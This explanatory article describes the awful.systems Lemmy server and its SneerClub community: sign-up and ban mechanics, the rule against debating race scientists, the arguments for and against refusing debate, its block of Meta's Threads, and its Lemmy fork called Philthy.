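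Gerard is also a long-standing Wikipedia editor. In July 2024 Tracing Woodgrains, a writer who had been active on The Motte, published a long essay accusing Gerard of using Wikipedia's rules about reliable sources to pursue personal disputes, including one with the rationalists. The essay is about Wikipedia and is not evidence about any decision on awful.systems. It is relevant to whether Gerard is impartial about SneerClub's targets, though the server was set up to mock them and was never presented as impartial.

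### From sign-up to ban

Some people post on awful.systems from accounts on other servers. In early 2026 irelephant, a user of lemmy.dbzer0.com, wrote a SneerClub post that had 131 points by April, tied for the highest score on the front page.

Lemmy's *About The Project* advertises that a username and password are enough to open an account. Lemmy's sign-up guide says that an email address is usually optional, but administrators can require one, which the newcomer must then confirm by clicking a link. They can also require a written application and approve each one by hand. It is unclear which of these awful.systems uses, though self seems to favour the application. When a simple spam attack took down another site in about April 2024, self called a sign-up queue an obvious precaution and one of the few defences against spam that Lemmy has.

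SneerClub's sidebar reads "This is sneer club, not debate club", with an exception for amusing debate. A bracketed line tells members especially not to debate "race scientists", meaning people who claim that some races are innately less intelligent than others. If any get in, "we ban and delete them as unsuitable for the server". The wording was the same in October 2024, according to a copy of the page from Awful Systems. TechTakes had no line about debate in September 2024, but an undated copy of its sidebar has one, so its moderators probably adopted the rule later.

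*FreeAssembly* is strictly non-commercial. Members must share their work under licences that let others reuse it, and nobody may demand work from anyone else. Members sometimes add a rule for a single thread. In April 2026, Soyweiser started a thread about an attack on somebody's house and ended the opening post with a reminder that there should be "no fed posting", slang for calls to violence of the sort that people suspect federal agents of posting as bait.

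Suppose a visitor from another server argues in SneerClub that differences in test scores between races are genetic. Any reader can report the comment, and the report goes to SneerClub's moderators and the server's administrators. A moderator can remove the comment, lock the discussion to new comments, or ban the visitor from the community. Lemmy also lets moderators remove everything a banned person has posted there, which is presumably what "ban and delete" means. An administrator can extend the ban to all of awful.systems. Lemmy records these actions in a public log, along with any reason given.

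Because self's summary gives no names or reasons for the "many" bans of 2023, it helps little in judging how strictly the administrators apply the rules. A warning from about late October 2025 is more informative. In a Stubsack thread, a member who had opened many of them reminded regulars and people "joining from elsewhere" that it was not a debate club, and that anyone tempted to treat it as one should "touch your nearest grass immediately". The member said the Stubsack was for mocking the outside world, not for settling "grand matters of ideology", unless someone could do so in an extraordinarily amusing way.

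The notice didn't name anyone or threaten a ban. It also widened the rule a little. The sidebar rule is mainly about hostile outsiders, but this warning seems to have followed a political quarrel among people who were otherwise welcome. It is unclear what the quarrel was about or whether any comments were removed.

### The case for refusing debate

SneerClub's members were discussing whether to argue with racists well before the move. In an archived thread from r/SneerClub, one participant thought it was much better to make your own arguments "on your own grounds" than to debunk someone else's, and reported at least marginal success. Another made an exception for sources so obviously awful that anyone citing them deserved mockery, and had used this approach against claims about race and IQ. Someone who had been banned from the Slate Star Codex subreddit replied that debunking might work on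 people just getting into such ideas, but that in places like that subreddit it was more likely to make people dig in.

The worry is that whoever makes the racists' claims chooses the subject and can make them again the next day, even if they are easy to answer. A careful rebuttal can take an evening, while a moderator can ban someone in about a minute. The commenter on Aaronson's blog who had lost to white nationalists with more time was describing the same problem.

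self gave a second reason in December 2023, which was to do with the people who read without posting. The regulars kept up a good atmosphere, in self's view, and set an example for any lurkers who might want to join them. Keeping the server's focus narrow would help to preserve this while making it "utterly inhospitable for bigots of all types". A FreeAssembly member expressed a similar view in about February 2025 by posting, under the heading of uplifting news, the announcement by the role-playing site RPG.net that it was officially a "No Nazis Bar". The phrase comes from a story about a bartender who throws out a polite customer in Nazi insignia, on the theory that he will otherwise bring his friends, and that they will eventually drive out everyone else.

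If a forum discourages debate, its members may never find out when they are wrong. SneerClub's moderators don't define "race scientist", and they decide what counts as "amusing". Someone who points out a factual mistake about a rationalist could easily look like they want a debate.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, criticizes sneering more generally in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, a post defending the removal of one of the site's users. He gives SneerClub and RationalWiki as examples of a "sneer attractor" that many online groups fall into. He argues that the trick of good sneer-club criticism is "to never actually say out loud what your problem ...", so that readers can each fill in a different objection and still enjoy the same joke. If he is right, a rule against debate makes matters worse, because targets who haven't been told what the objection is also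 have no place to respond.

This is true of some posts on awful.systems, particularly those that consist of a link and an insult, but not of others. In the Stubsack in about April 2024, blakestacey criticized a LessWrong post that tried to explain physics through information theory. According to the post, if you connect a box of gas to an empty box and forget where the particles are, you should expect to find half of them in each, and this explains why gases expand. blakestacey replied that the argument assumes the gas will spread, which is what it is meant to explain. blakestacey joked that, by the same logic, anyone who forgot which bottle held the vodka and which the orange juice would have mixed a screwdriver.

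blakestacey then made a mistake, or something close to one. The LessWrong post had given the entropy of a quantity spread evenly between 0 and x as log₂ x. blakestacey mocked this because the answer is negative whenever x is less than 1 (at x = ½, for example, it is −1), and complained that "these people just don't know any math". Another member, aio, pointed out that there is a version of entropy for continuous quantities in which the formula is correct. aio was right. Differential entropy, unlike the ordinary kind, can be negative. aio still thought that the LessWrong post had left out a lot of technical detail.

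So members do correct each other, even when the correction favours LessWrong. But aio had an awful.systems account and clearly shared the general opinion of LessWrong's physics. A better test would be a rationalist making the same point, and it is unclear whether a moderator would leave that comment up. The moderators' stated position, as far as they have one, is that the forum is not for settling arguments. LessWrong takes nearly the opposite approach. Habryka spent "many dozens of hours" writing the post that explained a single ban.

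### Threads and the wish to stay small

self was discussing the server's future because of Threads, the social network that Meta runs alongside Instagram. Meta had said that Threads would join the fediverse, and according to Hachyderm's *Threads Update* (2023), a notice from the administrators of a Mastodon server, it had begun testing the connection by 13 December 2023. The awful.systems announcement, by self, in *now that threads is starting to federate, they sure as fuck aren’t with us*, consisted mostly of a recipe for a commemorative cocktail of hard cider and bourbon in a smoked glass.

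The only reason given in the announcement is in its last instruction, to drink and think about "what AOL and then Google did to usenet". Usenet was a network of discussion groups that, much like the fediverse, no single company owned. In the 1990s the internet provider AOL gave its customers access, and they arrived faster than the regulars could teach them its customs. Google later bought the main archive of Usenet posts and became many people's way into the network. Users blamed it for neglecting the archive and letting in spam. The comparison suggests worries that Threads users would swamp the existing communities and that Meta would end up controlling a network it hadn't built.

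Many administrators shared these worries. The Nexus of Privacy's *Should the Fediverse welcome its new surveillance-capitalism overlords* (2023) describes a pact whose signatories had agreed to "block the hell outta" Meta's project, and contrasts it with the more hopeful policy of "trust but verify". It is unclear whether awful.systems signed the pact or reached the same decision on its own.

The block had little to stop at first. On 22 December only seven Threads users were successfully exchanging posts with Hachyderm, because faulty security certificates at Threads' end were holding up everyone else. Threads never flooded the fediverse later, either. Meta officially launched a test version of the connection in March 2024, but The Nexus of Privacy noted that by December 2025 the company had put the work into "maintenance mode". An opponent of the block could say that it guarded against something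 that never happened. A supporter could answer that a company that loses interest within two years is a poor partner for volunteers. The block had very little downside for awful.systems, but it didn't hide anything from Meta, which can read public posts on the web like anyone else.

Gerard has been just as suspicious of Bluesky, a social network that runs on a rival standard called the AT Protocol. In about September 2025 he described the protocol as "COMPLETELY OPEN except in all practice", because he thought the company talked about decentralisation while keeping control of parts that everyone else depended on.

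In the discussion about Threads, self said that awful.systems should "remain small enough to serve our regulars", with a handful of communities for sneering and a few for things people love. Running a very large server with no particular focus sounded miserable to self, and many administrators self had met seemed to regard it as "an unpaid job they hate but can't quit".

This limits the administrators' work more than the audience. When people read SneerClub from other servers, the administrators of those servers handle their passwords and complaints. An undated count made on another server shows 2,200 monthly active users for TechTakes, probably including many people from other servers. These visitors can still cause trouble in the comments, so a small server with popular communities may need more moderation than its number of accounts suggests.

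It is unclear which servers awful.systems blocks besides Threads. A Lemmy server normally publishes its block list on its own site, but other servers don't copy that page. Some connections were clearly working, since servers such as lemm.ee, infosec.pub and SDF received posts from awful.systems, and a user of discuss.tchncs.de joked in the Stubsack in 2024. Links to Mastodon were probably working too, because one SneerClub post from that summer ends with the tag "@sneerclub", which is how people post to a Lemmy community from Mastodon. The best-documented dispute is with Lemmy's developers, over software.

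### Philthy

By about April 2024, awful.systems was running Philthy, its own modified version of Lemmy. Lemmy's developers list Motörhead's lead singer first among the software's namesakes, so "Philthy" presumably refers to the band's drummer, Phil "Philthy Animal" Taylor.

When Philthy's maintainer later appealed for help on FreeAssembly, an FAQ-style reply explained why they had not sent their improvements to Lemmy instead. It said that Lemmy's developers "aggressively don't want to hear" about problems from people who run Lemmy sites, often don't seem to understand those problems, and had driven many administrators to give up. It quoted a developer called nutomic as saying that if people leave Lemmy, "it means less work and less complaints for us", and added that awful.systems was accepting the offer. The remark may sound harsher out of context. The reply also thanked the developers for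 their considerable efforts and pointed out that Philthy's code had the same licence as Lemmy's, so they could take anything they liked from it.

The maintainer's list of jobs included a feature the administrators lacked, which would remove posts from Mastodon once someone had deleted them on awful.systems. Without it, a moderator could ban a racist and delete the comments, but people following the community from Mastodon might still see them.

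The second was the "Firehose", an administrator-only page that would list everything leaving the server. Members of awful.systems can comment in communities all over the fediverse, and an administrator who doesn't read those communities can't easily tell what members say there. If a member behaved badly enough, the administrators might first learn of it when another server blocked all of awful.systems.

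It is unclear whether anyone finished either feature. The maintainer presented both as ideas for contributors, and had said in an earlier thread asking for requests only that easy or popular ones might get priority. Renaming the software was also still on the list of jobs, so it was presumably still called Lemmy at that point.

Keeping a separate version also created work, because somebody had to merge useful changes from Lemmy into Philthy by hand. The server code is in Rust, which many would-be contributors didn't know, and the maintainer warned that Lemmy's code was "the worst possible place" to learn it. The maintainer offered to start a thread for teaching Rust, and to write the server code for any feature if somebody else would build the user interface.
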